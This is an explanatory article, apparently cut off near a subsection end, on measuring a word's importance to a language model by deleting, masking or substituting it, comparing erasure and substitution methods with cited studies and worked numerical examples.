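# Measuring a word's importance to a language model by replacing it

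## What is measured when a word is changed

A word's importance to a language model is how much the model's output changes when someone alters that word and leaves the rest of the text alone. Researchers measure it to explain single predictions, such as why a program labelled a film review as positive, and to audit systems that people already rely on. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, describe a model that answers legal questions. Its answer ought to depend on the alleged crime, so if changing the person's name also changes the answer, someone should investigate. The measurement requires no access to the model's internals, since the experimenter only compares the model's outputs for two versions of a text.

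The two kinds of edit are erasure, which deletes the word or replaces it with a blank symbol, and substitution, which replaces it with one or more real words. They can give the same word in the same sentence very different importance scores.

### The model and the score

Here, a language model is a function that takes text and returns probabilities. A sentiment classifier returns a probability for each label, perhaps 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". A model that writes text returns a probability for each possible next token. The model whose output the experimenter wants to explain is called the target model.

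Language models process text as tokens, and a token may be a whole word or a piece of one. People mostly want scores for words, so researchers have to relate tokens to words. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, grouped tokens into words at spaces and punctuation marks before deleting words from the input of Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 models. When the word whose prediction they were tracking spanned several tokens, they followed only its first token, because the model predicts that one from the preceding text alone.

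The importance score is a subtraction. Let f(x) be the probability that the target model gives to some chosen output when it receives the text x, and let x′ be the same text after the edit (the edited input, or counterfactual input). Then

importance score = f(x) − f(x′)

A positive score means the model was more confident with the original word, and a negative score means it was more confident after the edit. A score near zero means this particular edit made little difference, but it doesn't establish that the word is unimportant. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, observe that people often present importance scores without mentioning any counterfactual, although a feature can only be important by comparison with one. A report that a word has an importance of 0.30 is therefore incomplete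 unless it also states what replaced the word.

### Three edits to one sentence

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "The acting is great" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Edit | Edited input | P(positive) | Score of "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The acting is | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Placeholder | The acting is [MASK] | 0.70 | 0.20 |
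| Substitution | The acting is good | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Substitution | The acting is terrible | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The scores for one word in one sentence and one model run from 0.05 to 0.80. All of them are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Deleting "great" tests what the classifier would do if the word were absent. Replacing it with the placeholder tests what the classifier would do if some word were there but unreadable. Substitution tests what would happen if the reviewer had written another word, so the score depends on which word is used. It is 0.05 for "good", which this classifier hardly distinguishes from "great", and 0.80 for "terrible", which it distinguishes very sharply.

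Real classifiers show the same spread. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) distinguish how a model would react if a token were absent from how it would react if other tokens replaced it. In their example, a classifier gives the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, so the comma's score is 0.089, which is high for a comma. Replacing it with "a" gives a probability of 0.977 and a score of 0.002, while replacing it with "not" gives a probability of 0.457 and a score of 0.522.

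Kim and colleagues attribute the padding result to the input being out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text the target model learned from. Hase and colleagues use the term for any input that does not come from the distribution of the training data, or of the fine-tuning data if the model was further trained for a specific task. Deleting a word can also produce such inputs. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great".

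Researchers disagree about how much the placeholder causes out-of-distribution artefacts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) changes "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand" for large language models, and claims that this cancels the meaning of "green" without such artefacts. Kim and colleagues had decided not to test [MASK] as a way to erase words, because their target classifiers had not been trained on the symbol for their task. Whether the placeholder is harmless probably has to be checked for each model, since it depends on what the model was trained on.

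Substituting another word avoids strange symbols, but the experimenter needs a source of substitutes. Rauba and colleagues take a token's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, a numerical map on which related words tend to lie close together. Kim and colleagues use a second model, here called the replacement model, to propose words that fit the gap. Their replacement model is BERT, a masked language model, which means it learned by filling blanks using the text on both sides. Left-to-right models, the type behind today's chatbots, predict each token only from the text before it. To get proposals from BERT, the experimenter replaces the original word with [MASK], and BERT returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary of more than 30,000. The doubts about [MASK] concern feeding it to the target model and don't apply here, because BERT learned to fill such gaps.

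Suppose the replacement model, given "The acting is [MASK]", proposes "great" with probability 0.5, "good" with 0.3, "fine" with 0.1 and "terrible" with 0.1. These substitutes and their probabilities form a replacement distribution. The experimenter can pick one word from it or average over many. Suppose the experimenter picks "fine", and the classifier gives the new sentence a 0.65 probability of being positive.

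### What the edit causes, and why

Changing a word is an intervention, because the experimenter sets the word and holds the rest of the text fixed. If the classifier always returns the same probabilities for the same text, the edit caused any change in those probabilities. Comparing different reviews doesn't isolate the word's effect in this way. If the classifier rates a thousand reviews containing "great" higher than other reviews, the difference might come from "great" or from other words that enthusiastic reviewers tend to write, such as "superb" and "moving".

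Deleting a word can change a model's prediction even when the word contributes no facts about the question. In one case from Jiang and colleagues, a model was partway through writing out its reasoning, and the most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. When they deleted the word "and" from the earlier text and kept every other word, "complete" fell to 8.5%. "Significant" stayed at 12.1% and became the most likely next word.

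The drop of 5.9 percentage points after deleting "and" fits several explanations equally well. Perhaps the model used "and" as a signal that a certain kind of phrase was coming. Perhaps the sentence was ungrammatical without it, and the model is less predictable on ungrammatical text. Deletion also moves every later token one position forward, which could affect the output because models use each token's position. Jiang and colleagues used plain deletion to find the influential words, but when they went on to suppress the influence of chosen prompt words, they left the words in place and set the model's stored values for them to zero, partly to avoid shifting positions.

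Hase and colleagues make a similar distinction. They concede that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what made its confidence drop. But they object that people expect the score to show how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence for or against a decision. On an out-of-distribution input, the output also depends on other things, such as the random initial weights. Two classifiers trained on the same data could therefore give "great" different scores because they react differently to a blank, even if they had learned the same thing about "great".

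To explain why an edit changed the output, and not only show that it did, the experimenter needs a valid counterfactual. This is an edited input that changes the property the conclusion is about and nothing else that could explain the change in output. If the conclusion is about a reviewer's verdict, replacing "great" with "terrible" comes close. Deleting "great" changes the grammar and length of the review as well as the verdict, so any of the three could explain the change in output.

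Faithfulness is the degree to which importance scores reflect what the target model used, whether or not people find them convincing. Scores that people find convincing are called plausible, but they may not be faithful. Most readers would accept "great" as the most important word in "The acting is great", even if the score had nothing to do with the classifier. Faithful scores can also look wrong to readers. Jiang and colleagues showed human annotators 150 words whose deletion had changed a prediction of Qwen-3.5-4B, although the model, when asked, predicted that deleting them would change nothing. The annotators rated 87% of these words superfluous to the reasoning step. Jumelet points out that faithfulness is hard to check because researchers would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model reached its decision.

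### Where the method comes from

Averaging over replacements is older than today's language models. In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko set out to explain the decisions of any type of classifier, including those that work on tables of attributes. They measured an attribute's contribution by comparing the classifier's ordinary prediction with the prediction it would make without knowing that attribute's value. They estimated the second prediction by running the classifier with each possible value and averaging the results, giving common values more weight, because many classifiers cannot handle a missing value. This is easy for an attribute such as colour, which may have five values, but a word has tens of thousands of possible replacements, most of which make nonsense of the sentence.

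Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) made erasure a standard tool for language with *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, 50 in their case. They first set one number at a time to zero to see how much worse the network did at tasks such as naming parts of speech. They then erased whole words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. On that scale, deleting "great" in the worked example scores about 3.8 instead of 0.30, even though the edit and the probabilities are the same.

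Their three sentiment models were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Larger designs have long since replaced them. Erasing "greatest" scored 9.463 on average for the most accurate model and 0.742 for the simplest, so a word's importance depends on the model as well as the word. The experiments on single numbers also support this. In one widely used set of word representations, one of the 50 numbers dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the network, another became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop, which shows that a trained model can rely heavily on something its task does not require.

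Li and colleagues also found a use for negative scores. The phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is strongly positive, but erasing "bonehead" moved the network's output closer to the correct label. The network had evidently treated the word as criticism of the film. Words like this are more useful for finding a model's mistakes than the highest-ranked words.

### The decisions to make

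Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing explanation methods differ along three lines: how they remove a feature, what behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. With words, the removal alone involves several choices, and somebody also has to test the result. An experimenter who wants to score a word has to decide:

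- whether to delete the word, blank it out or replace it;
- which words may replace it, how many of them to try, and how much weight to give each;
- how to check what else the replacement changed, such as the grammar of the sentence;
- which output to track (the probability of a label, the next token or a whole generated answer) and on what scale to compare it;
- how to combine the results of several edits into one score;
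- what evidence would show that the score is faithful to the target model.

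## Deciding whether to delete a word or replace it

Deleting a word is the simplest edit, and it needs no second model. The main reason to replace the word instead is that deleting it produces text the target model never learned to handle. Hase and colleagues make this argument most fully.

### The argument against erasure

The argument has four steps:

1. Erasure produces inputs unlike the text in the training data.
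2. The model therefore had no chance to learn from data how to respond to them.
3. It responds anyway, and its response depends partly on accidents of training, such as the random initial weights and the order of the training examples.
4. The importance score is calculated from that response, so it depends on the same accidents.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, the experimenter replaces it with [MASK]. Every input is one word long, so the edited input is always just [MASK]. Every score therefore depends on the classifier's output for [MASK], even though no training example contained that symbol.

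Suppose someone trains two such classifiers on the same dictionary, starting from different random weights (the numbers here are invented). Both learn the same thing about "decent", giving it a 0.60 probability of being positive. For [MASK], the first returns 0.40 and the second 0.70. The score of "decent" is then 0.20 in the first classifier and −0.10 in the second, so the word appears to count towards a positive label in one and against it in the other.

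BERT saw [MASK] while learning to fill blanks, but that taught it to guess missing words, not to judge whether a blank is positive or negative. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, say that such models usually train with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked. They also expect a model to forget [MASK] when it is fine-tuned on text without that symbol.

An older version of the argument, which Hase and colleagues credit to Hooker and colleagues, is that nobody can tell whether the model did worse because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase and colleagues concede that this ambiguity doesn't exist for a single trained model, because the edit clearly caused the change. Asking what would have happened if the blank had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

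Their own objection is to how people interpret the score. They call scores that partly reflect a random seed "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

How much this matters depends on why someone is measuring. A researcher who wants to know what classifiers learn from film reviews should worry if a second training run could reverse the sign of a score. An auditor has one deployed model, and its behaviour affects people even when that behaviour is an accident of training. If users send texts with words missing, the auditor needs to know how the model responds to them, whether or not it learned that response from data. But users hardly ever send [MASK], so this is a better reason to use deletion than to use placeholders.

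Some deletions also leave ordinary text, as when "very" is removed from "The acting is very good". Even when the result is less natural, one missing word rarely causes a classifier to make a mistake. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting a single token lowered accuracy by only about one to five percentage points.

### Five ways of removing words

Hase and colleagues also measured how badly different kinds of removal disturb a classifier. They used BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, training each with ten random seeds on two tasks. One was SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. The other was SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

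- deleting the tokens, which shortens the text;
- putting [MASK] in their place;
- setting the numbers that represent each token to zero;
- attention masking, which leaves the text as it is but stops the model from using information from the chosen tokens;
- averaging the classifier's predictions over substitutes from a masked language model.

One study treated a model's accuracy on the edited text as a sign of how unfamiliar the text was to it. Accuracy was highest when the word was hidden with attention masking or replaced with [MASK]. On SNLI, the better of these two methods beat the best alternative by up to 1.61 percentage points with BERT and 5.48 with RoBERTa. On SST-2, the largest gaps were 2.42 and 4.72 points. Zeroing the numbers that represent the word was up to 10.45 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse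 than the best method.

The comparison that made replacement look bad was uneven. Hase and colleagues tried only one random selection of tokens per input for averaging, because it was more than ten times slower. For the other four methods, they tried ten and took the majority prediction, which is usually more accurate than a single prediction.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how unfamiliar the edited text is to a classifier when the edit inserts real words. If the replacement model fills "The acting is [MASK]" with "terrible", a positive review becomes negative. A classifier that then labels it negative is correct, but the experiment counts this as an error because it still uses the original label. Blanking out the word doesn't reverse the review's sentiment. The comparison is therefore good evidence for preferring [MASK] or attention masking to zeros in these classifiers, but it doesn't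 show that deleting one word is better than replacing it.

### Training the model on edited inputs

If the model never learned to handle gaps, it can be trained on inputs that have them. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every input to each training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random.

Hase and colleagues argue that the copy without the word "great" should keep the label "positive" because the classifier should learn to make the best prediction it can from the words that remain. If 70% of the training reviews that begin "The acting is" are positive, a well-trained classifier should give that fragment a probability of about 0.70 of being positive. The output for a gap is then the model's prediction when it doesn't know the word. Averaging over substitutes is another way to estimate that prediction.

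With this training, BERT's accuracy on edited SNLI inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Hase and colleagues did not train on averaged substitutes because that would have taken too much compute.

Training on text with gaps also changed the importance measurements. One test used a random search to find the words whose removal would lower a classifier's confidence most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words it found lowered confidence by 55.78 points in the ordinary classifiers and by 31.62 in those trained on gaps. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs can strongly influence such measurements, since it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with text it has never learned to handle.

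Madsen and colleagues extended the remedy to RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. They masked half of each training batch at random rates between 0% and 100%, so the model would learn to handle any number of gaps. They then used a statistical test to compare the model's internal activity on newly masked inputs with its activity on masked validation data. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar. They argue that scores based on masking are valid only after this kind of training, and report that the training made those scores consistently more faithful.

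The remedy works for a classifier that someone is still building. It doesn't help an auditor who can only send text to a finished model. Retraining a model that people already use would change it, so the explanations would describe the retrained model instead of the one in use.

### How unfamiliar the edited text is

Researchers can measure how unusual an edited text is to a left-to-right model because the model assigns a probability to each token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) did this in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They fine-tuned one version for each classification task and used the other, an instruction-tuned model, without further training.

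They measured negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. They counted an edited text as out-of-distribution if its value was above the 99th percentile for 200 unedited examples. About 1% of the unedited examples are also above this threshold, so a rate near 1% for edited texts is no higher than normal.

They removed between 10% and 50% of each text's tokens, starting with those an importance method ranked highest. They trained three editor models, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B, to fill the gaps with real words that fit a requested label. The table gives the percentage of edited SST-2 sentences that were out of distribution. The ranges cover three ways of ranking the tokens and, in the first row, all three editors.

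| Edit | Fine-tuned Gemma-2b | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes from an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| [MASK] | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| [UNK] | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the instruction-tuned model, substitution was clearly the least disruptive edit, and placeholders were more disruptive than deletion. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found the same pattern with other ranking methods and on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The fine-tuned model's rates were a little higher in some of those tests, reaching 3.4% on SST-2 and 8.8% on AG-News.

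The fine-tuned model's low rates don't show that erasure is safe for it, because the test used each model to measure how unusual its own inputs were. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh describe fine-tuned models as resilient to damaged inputs, but they also note that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language needed to recognise unusual text. A model that has become worse at recognising such text will flag fewer unusual inputs, even if it never learned how to classify them.

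*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) both claim that [MASK] is harmless in large language models. The high rates for placeholders in Gemma are a reason to check this claim before accepting it. However, these rates come from one small model and from edits to at least a tenth of the text, so they may be lower when an experimenter masks one word in a larger model.

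*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deleting a word can shift the input away from familiar text. It also notes that many programs insert a baseline token to keep the length or tokenization stable. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, inserting [MASK] or [UNK] would have made the text more unusual.

The kind of edit also affected which explanation methods looked best. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked several methods using each kind of edit. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings largely agreed. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed closely, so a researcher who used blanks could have ranked a different method first just by changing the type of blank.

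### How many words it takes to flip a prediction

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used the editors to test whether importance methods find the words that matter. They masked the 10% of tokens that a method ranked highest, and an editor filled the gaps to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier's prediction didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to a total of 50%. A method that finds the influential words should need fewer edits to change the prediction.

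One of the methods, erasure, scored each token by setting it to zero and measuring the change in output. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, the editors had to change 33% to 37% of the tokens when they followed the erasure ranking and 44% to 46% with a random one. With the instruction-tuned model, they had to change about 41% with the erasure ranking and 44% to 45% with a random one.

These averages understate the differences, because a prediction that never flipped counts as 50%. The share of predictions that did flip is easier to interpret:

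| SST-2 predictions flipped | Erasure ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2b | 47.5–56.5% | 18.5–23.5% |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma-2b | 26.5–32.5% | 18.5–23.0% |

Erasure can find influential words even though it feeds the model unnatural inputs. Its advantage was much smaller in the instruction-tuned model. The unnatural inputs may not be the only cause, since gradient methods, which don't remove words, also lost much of their advantage on SST-2. On AG-News, no method consistently beat random order for the instruction-tuned model.

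Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the test has its own weakness. An editor trained to produce text with a given label may learn to exploit shortcuts in the classifier. A flipped prediction then shows that the editor could change the output, but not necessarily that the original words had caused the first prediction.

### Words whose absence matters

Deleting words takes less computation than replacing them. Scoring every word in a 20-word review by deletion takes 21 runs of the target model, one for the original and one for each deletion. Trying ten substitutes per word takes 201 runs, plus the runs of the replacement model. Deletion also doesn't depend on which substitutes another model generates.

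More importantly, deletion measures the effect of a word's presence. Substitution can't do this, because there is always some word in the slot. The difference is clearest with "not". Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities (again invented):

| Text | P(positive) | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is not great | 0.15 | – |
| The acting is great | 0.90 | −0.75 |
| The acting is hardly great | 0.20 | −0.05 |
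| The acting is truly great | 0.94 | −0.79 |

The scores are negative because "not" lowers the probability of a positive label. When "hardly" replaces "not", "not" seems to have almost no effect, but only because "hardly" has nearly the same effect. When "truly" replaces it, the score includes the extra praise that "truly" adds. Only deletion compares the sentence with its plain affirmative version, and the result is ordinary English, so the out-of-distribution argument against deletion has little force here.

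"Very" raises the same problem with a smaller effect. If "The acting is very good" gets 0.89 and "The acting is good" gets 0.85, then "very" adds 0.04. Replacing it with "really" might also give 0.89 and so a score of zero, which would show only that the classifier treats the two words alike. Replacing it with "fairly" might give 0.70 and a score of 0.19, which is larger than 0.04 because "fairly" weakens the praise.

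The substitutes for "the" in "The acting is great", such as "this", "its" and "their", change what the sentence refers to. A replacement model would probably also give most of its probability to "the" itself, so the average edited input would be almost the same as the original. Deleting the word gives "Acting is great", which sounds like a hasty note.

People who are learning English often leave out articles, and an auditor may want to know whether a program that grades essays lowers their scores for it. Deleting "the" imitates this mistake. The edited text may be ungrammatical and unlike the training data, but these writers will submit text like it. Replacing "the" with a natural-sounding word would not reproduce the mistake that the auditor wants to study.

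Replacing a word usually gives a clearer comparison than deleting it when the sentence needs a word in that position, as with "great" in "The acting is great".

### The same choice inside the network

Researchers face a similar choice when they trace a word's effect through the network. Activation patching, a common technique, copies the numbers that one part of a network produces (its activations) from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on an altered prompt. In a third run, the experimenter uses the altered prompt again but replaces one part's activations with the saved ones. If the model answers "Paris" again, that part probably carries the relevant information.

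One way to alter the prompt is to swap "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Another is to add large random numbers to the numbers that represent the original words. This noise acts much like a blank, since it removes information about the original words without putting other words in their place.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping words on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggested that the model processes the fact there. With swapped words, the peak was hardly visible. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect, since swapping gave the more concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

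Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified components that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Over 500 unaltered sentences, these components gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the components behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. When the researchers added noise instead, the components gave the two names similar amounts of attention, 0.26 and 0.21.

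Split attention alone doesn't prove that noise damaged the mechanism, because a working model that couldn't tell which name came second might also divide its attention. In a more informative experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the activations of another group of components, which normally guide the ones that copy the name. This restored all of the model's preference for the right answer after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information, but they call their evidence tentative. The largest model they tested had about 6 billion parameters.

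They recommend swapping whenever possible, and using noise only when no similar word exists or the substitute has a different number of tokens. But a swap can reveal only processing that differs between the two words. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so a component that responds to landmarks in general may behave the same way in both runs and go unnoticed. Replacing "not" with "hardly" has the same problem.

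The direction of copying matters too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying original activations into the altered run shows which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying altered activations into the original run shows which ones are necessary for it. Zhang and Nanda tested only the first direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, by default copies activations from a rejected answer into the run on a preferred one. It can also set activations to zero, but labels that option out-of-distribution by construction.

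### A rule for choosing

The experimenter should first decide what to compare the original text with:

- **The text without the word:** delete it, provided that what remains is something a person might write or the system might receive. This suits "not", "very" and missing articles.
- **The text with a different word:** substitute. This also suits words that the sentence can't do without.
- **The text with the word unknown:** use [MASK] or attention masking if the model's training for the task included such gaps. Otherwise, average over substitutes. If that costs too much for a BERT-type classifier, Hase and colleagues' results favour [MASK] or attention masking over zeros.

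For an instruction-tuned model, the Gemma results are a good reason to avoid placeholders unless the experimenter has checked how that model handles them.

When both deletion and substitution make sense, it is worth running both and reporting the scores separately. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, instead averaged their results over deletion, attention masking and [MASK]. Averaging makes a conclusion less dependent on any one method, but it hides disagreements between methods. In the example with "not", deleting the word gives −0.75 and replacing it with "hardly" gives −0.05. The average, −0.40, would hide the fact that the classifier reacts strongly to negation and treats "not" and "hardly" almost alike.

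## Choosing the replacement words

A substitution score depends on which word replaces the original, so the choice of substitutes determines what the score measures. In the worked example, "great" scored 0.05 when replaced with "good" and 0.80 when replaced with "terrible". If an experimenter gives "good", "fine" and "terrible" equal weight, the average output is 0.53 and the score is 0.37. That score compares "great" with a mixture of adjectives that reviewers probably don't use in equal proportions.

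### Sources of substitutes

The simplest source of replacement words is the model's whole vocabulary. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (Chen, Jiang and Tu, 2024) defines two ways to draw from it. The first makes every token equally likely. The second draws tokens in proportion to their frequency in a large body of text, so "the" comes up far more often than "carburettor". Neither method takes the sentence into account, so they produce edits such as "The acting is carburettor" and "The acting is the". The score then compares the original word with an arbitrary token. Most of these edits are nonsense, which brings back the out-of-distribution problem that led researchers to substitution.

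Random words reliably remove the original word's meaning. Chen and colleagues used substitutes to train BERT classifiers to rely on keywords that people had marked as important. In the setting with the least training data, on commands to a voice assistant, accuracy was 75.79% with uniform random words and 70.93% with BERT's proposals. Chen and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the gap based on one example, in which BERT's substitutes for a keyword mostly kept the sentence's meaning, while random words removed it. This result is about training, so it doesn't show that random words give more faithful importance scores.

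Restricting the draw to words of the same part of speech prevents most grammatical errors. The substitutes for "great" are then adjectives, and the score measures the effect of "great" compared with that of adjectives in general. Many of the resulting sentences still make no sense, such as "The acting is triangular". Some are also still ungrammatical. Replacing "sleeps" with "admires" in "The director sleeps" leaves a verb without its object.

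Rauba and colleagues take replacements from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. These are meant to be small changes, so the score measures how sensitive the output is to small changes. But which changes count as small depends on the embedding. Many embeddings place words close together if people use them in similar contexts, as they do with "good" and "bad". The neighbours of "great" may therefore include both "excellent" and "terrible", and the average will mix a slight change of wording with a reversal of meaning. An experimenter can catch this by reading the list of neighbours before calculating the score.

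Replacing a word with a synonym tests whether the output depends on wording when the meaning stays the same. An auditor can use this to check whether a program treats "attorney" and "lawyer" alike. A score near zero suggests that it does, though the program may still rely heavily on the meaning the two words share. Dictionaries list synonyms for every sense of a word, so a replacement may change the meaning, as when "great" in the sense of "excellent" becomes "large".

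To test one particular difference, the experimenter can choose the replacement deliberately, such as "terrible" for "great" or one person's name for another's. This makes the question explicit and the result easy to interpret. But the experimenter can also make "great" look important by picking "terrible", or unimportant by picking "good", so it is safer to choose the replacement before looking at any outputs. A result for one pair is also weak evidence about other pairs, because a classifier that separates "great" from "terrible" may not separate "great" from "mediocre".

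### Proposals from a language model

A masked language model such as BERT bases its proposed replacements on the whole sentence, and Kim and colleagues give an example where this helps. In a negative review containing the words "bit" and "disappointing", their method gave "bit" a negative score, meaning that the word lowered the classifier's confidence in the negative label. They explain that "bit" softens the criticism compared with stronger possible replacements, such as "very". Replacing "bit" with a padding symbol didn't show this effect, because there was no stronger word to compare it with.

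The proposed words can also change the output in opposite directions. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) tests a RoBERTa classifier on the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", using BERT to draw 100 substitutes for "forced". The classifier's probability for the negative label was about 1 with "cold", 0.63 with "bold" and 0.0007 with "warm". An average over these words therefore depends heavily on how often BERT draws each one.

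BERT drew "familiar" most often, nine times. This turns the review into "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which nobody would write. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can produce grammatical sentences that make no sense for the task, and that some of its sentences aren't grammatical.

The experimenter also has to decide how many proposals to keep. Running the target model on every token in BERT's vocabulary would take too long, so Kim and colleagues keep only those with a probability above 0.00001 and rescale the probabilities. Pham and colleagues keep the ten most likely, which cover an average of 81% of the probability for film reviews. They reached the same overall conclusions with both cutoffs, but the scores of individual words could differ a lot. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.72, and in one review "emotionally" scored 0.40 with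 the first cutoff and 4.08 with the second, on a logarithmic scale.

A cutoff can matter this much because an unlikely substitute may change the output more than all the likely ones. In the worked example, "fine" and "terrible" each have a probability of 0.1. If the experimenter drops them and rescales the probabilities of the other two words, the score of "great" falls from 0.12 to 0.02.

An experimenter could ask a large language model for a substitute with particular properties, such as an adjective that is less enthusiastic than "great" but just as formal. The instruction would then determine what the measurement tests. However, a list of ten suggestions doesn't come with probabilities, so the experimenter has to invent the weights. If asked for a rewritten sentence instead of a single word, the model may also change other words. Its next-token probabilities would supply weights, but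 they depend only on the text before the gap, so the proposed words may not fit the rest of the review.

### Predictable words get low scores

The proposals of a masked language model usually include the original word, and this causes the main difficulty with the method. Let q be the probability that the replacement model gives to the original word. Let m be the target model's average output over the other words, after rescaling their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average output over all the proposals is then q × f(x) + (1 − q) × m, because putting the original word back simply gives the original output again. Subtracting this average from the original output gives

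score = f(x) − [q × f(x) + (1 − q) × m] = (1 − q) × (f(x) − m)

In the worked example, q is 0.5. The other words are "good", "fine" and "terrible", with rescaled probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so m is 0.66. The score is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.66) = 0.12.

Now suppose that the replacement model raises the probability of "great" to 0.98, while the other words keep the same proportions. The score falls to 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048. "Great" now looks 25 times less important only because the replacement model gives it a higher probability. The target model and its outputs for the four sentences haven't changed.

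Pham and colleagues found this problem in real reviews. One review calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". When they masked "stepping", BERT gave it a probability of 0.9793, with "rolling" next at 0.0050. When they masked "stone", BERT gave it 0.9760. The difference f(x) − m can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed 1 − q, which is about 0.02 for each of these words. People had marked both words as important to the positive verdict. Pham and colleagues then replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and both words' scores stayed near zero each time.

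BERT's first choice of replacement was the original word for about 49% of the words in the film reviews and 65% in a reading-comprehension dataset, where the passages are longer (about 300 tokens) and so contain more clues. The shares were similar for words that people had marked as important, at 41% in the reviews and 69% in the passages. When BERT's first choice was the original word, it gave that word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues use the lower figure to derive a ceiling of 0.19 on the score.

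The ceiling of 1 − q applies only when the score is a difference between two probabilities. Pham and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues before them, calculated their scores on a logarithmic scale, where a tiny drop from near-certainty can produce a large score. A high q still reduces the score on that scale, but the score can exceed 1 − q.

A low score for "stepping" can be correct. Harbecke and Alt use the same kind of average in their score, which they describe as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. A reader can guess the missing word in "a good … stone for director Sprecher", so seeing it adds almost no information. The score is misleading when taken as the effect of using a different word.

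It also makes comparisons between words unreliable. Suppose one word has an effect, f(x) − m, of 0.80, but the replacement model gives it a probability of 0.98. Its score is 0.016. Another word with an effect of only 0.05 and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.025, so it ranks higher despite its much smaller effect.

### Leaving out the original word

One remedy is to remove the original word from the proposals and average over the others. The score is then f(x) − m, which is 0.24 in the worked example whether q is 0.5 or 0.98. This also changes the question, which is now how the output would differ if the reviewer had used another word that fits the gap.

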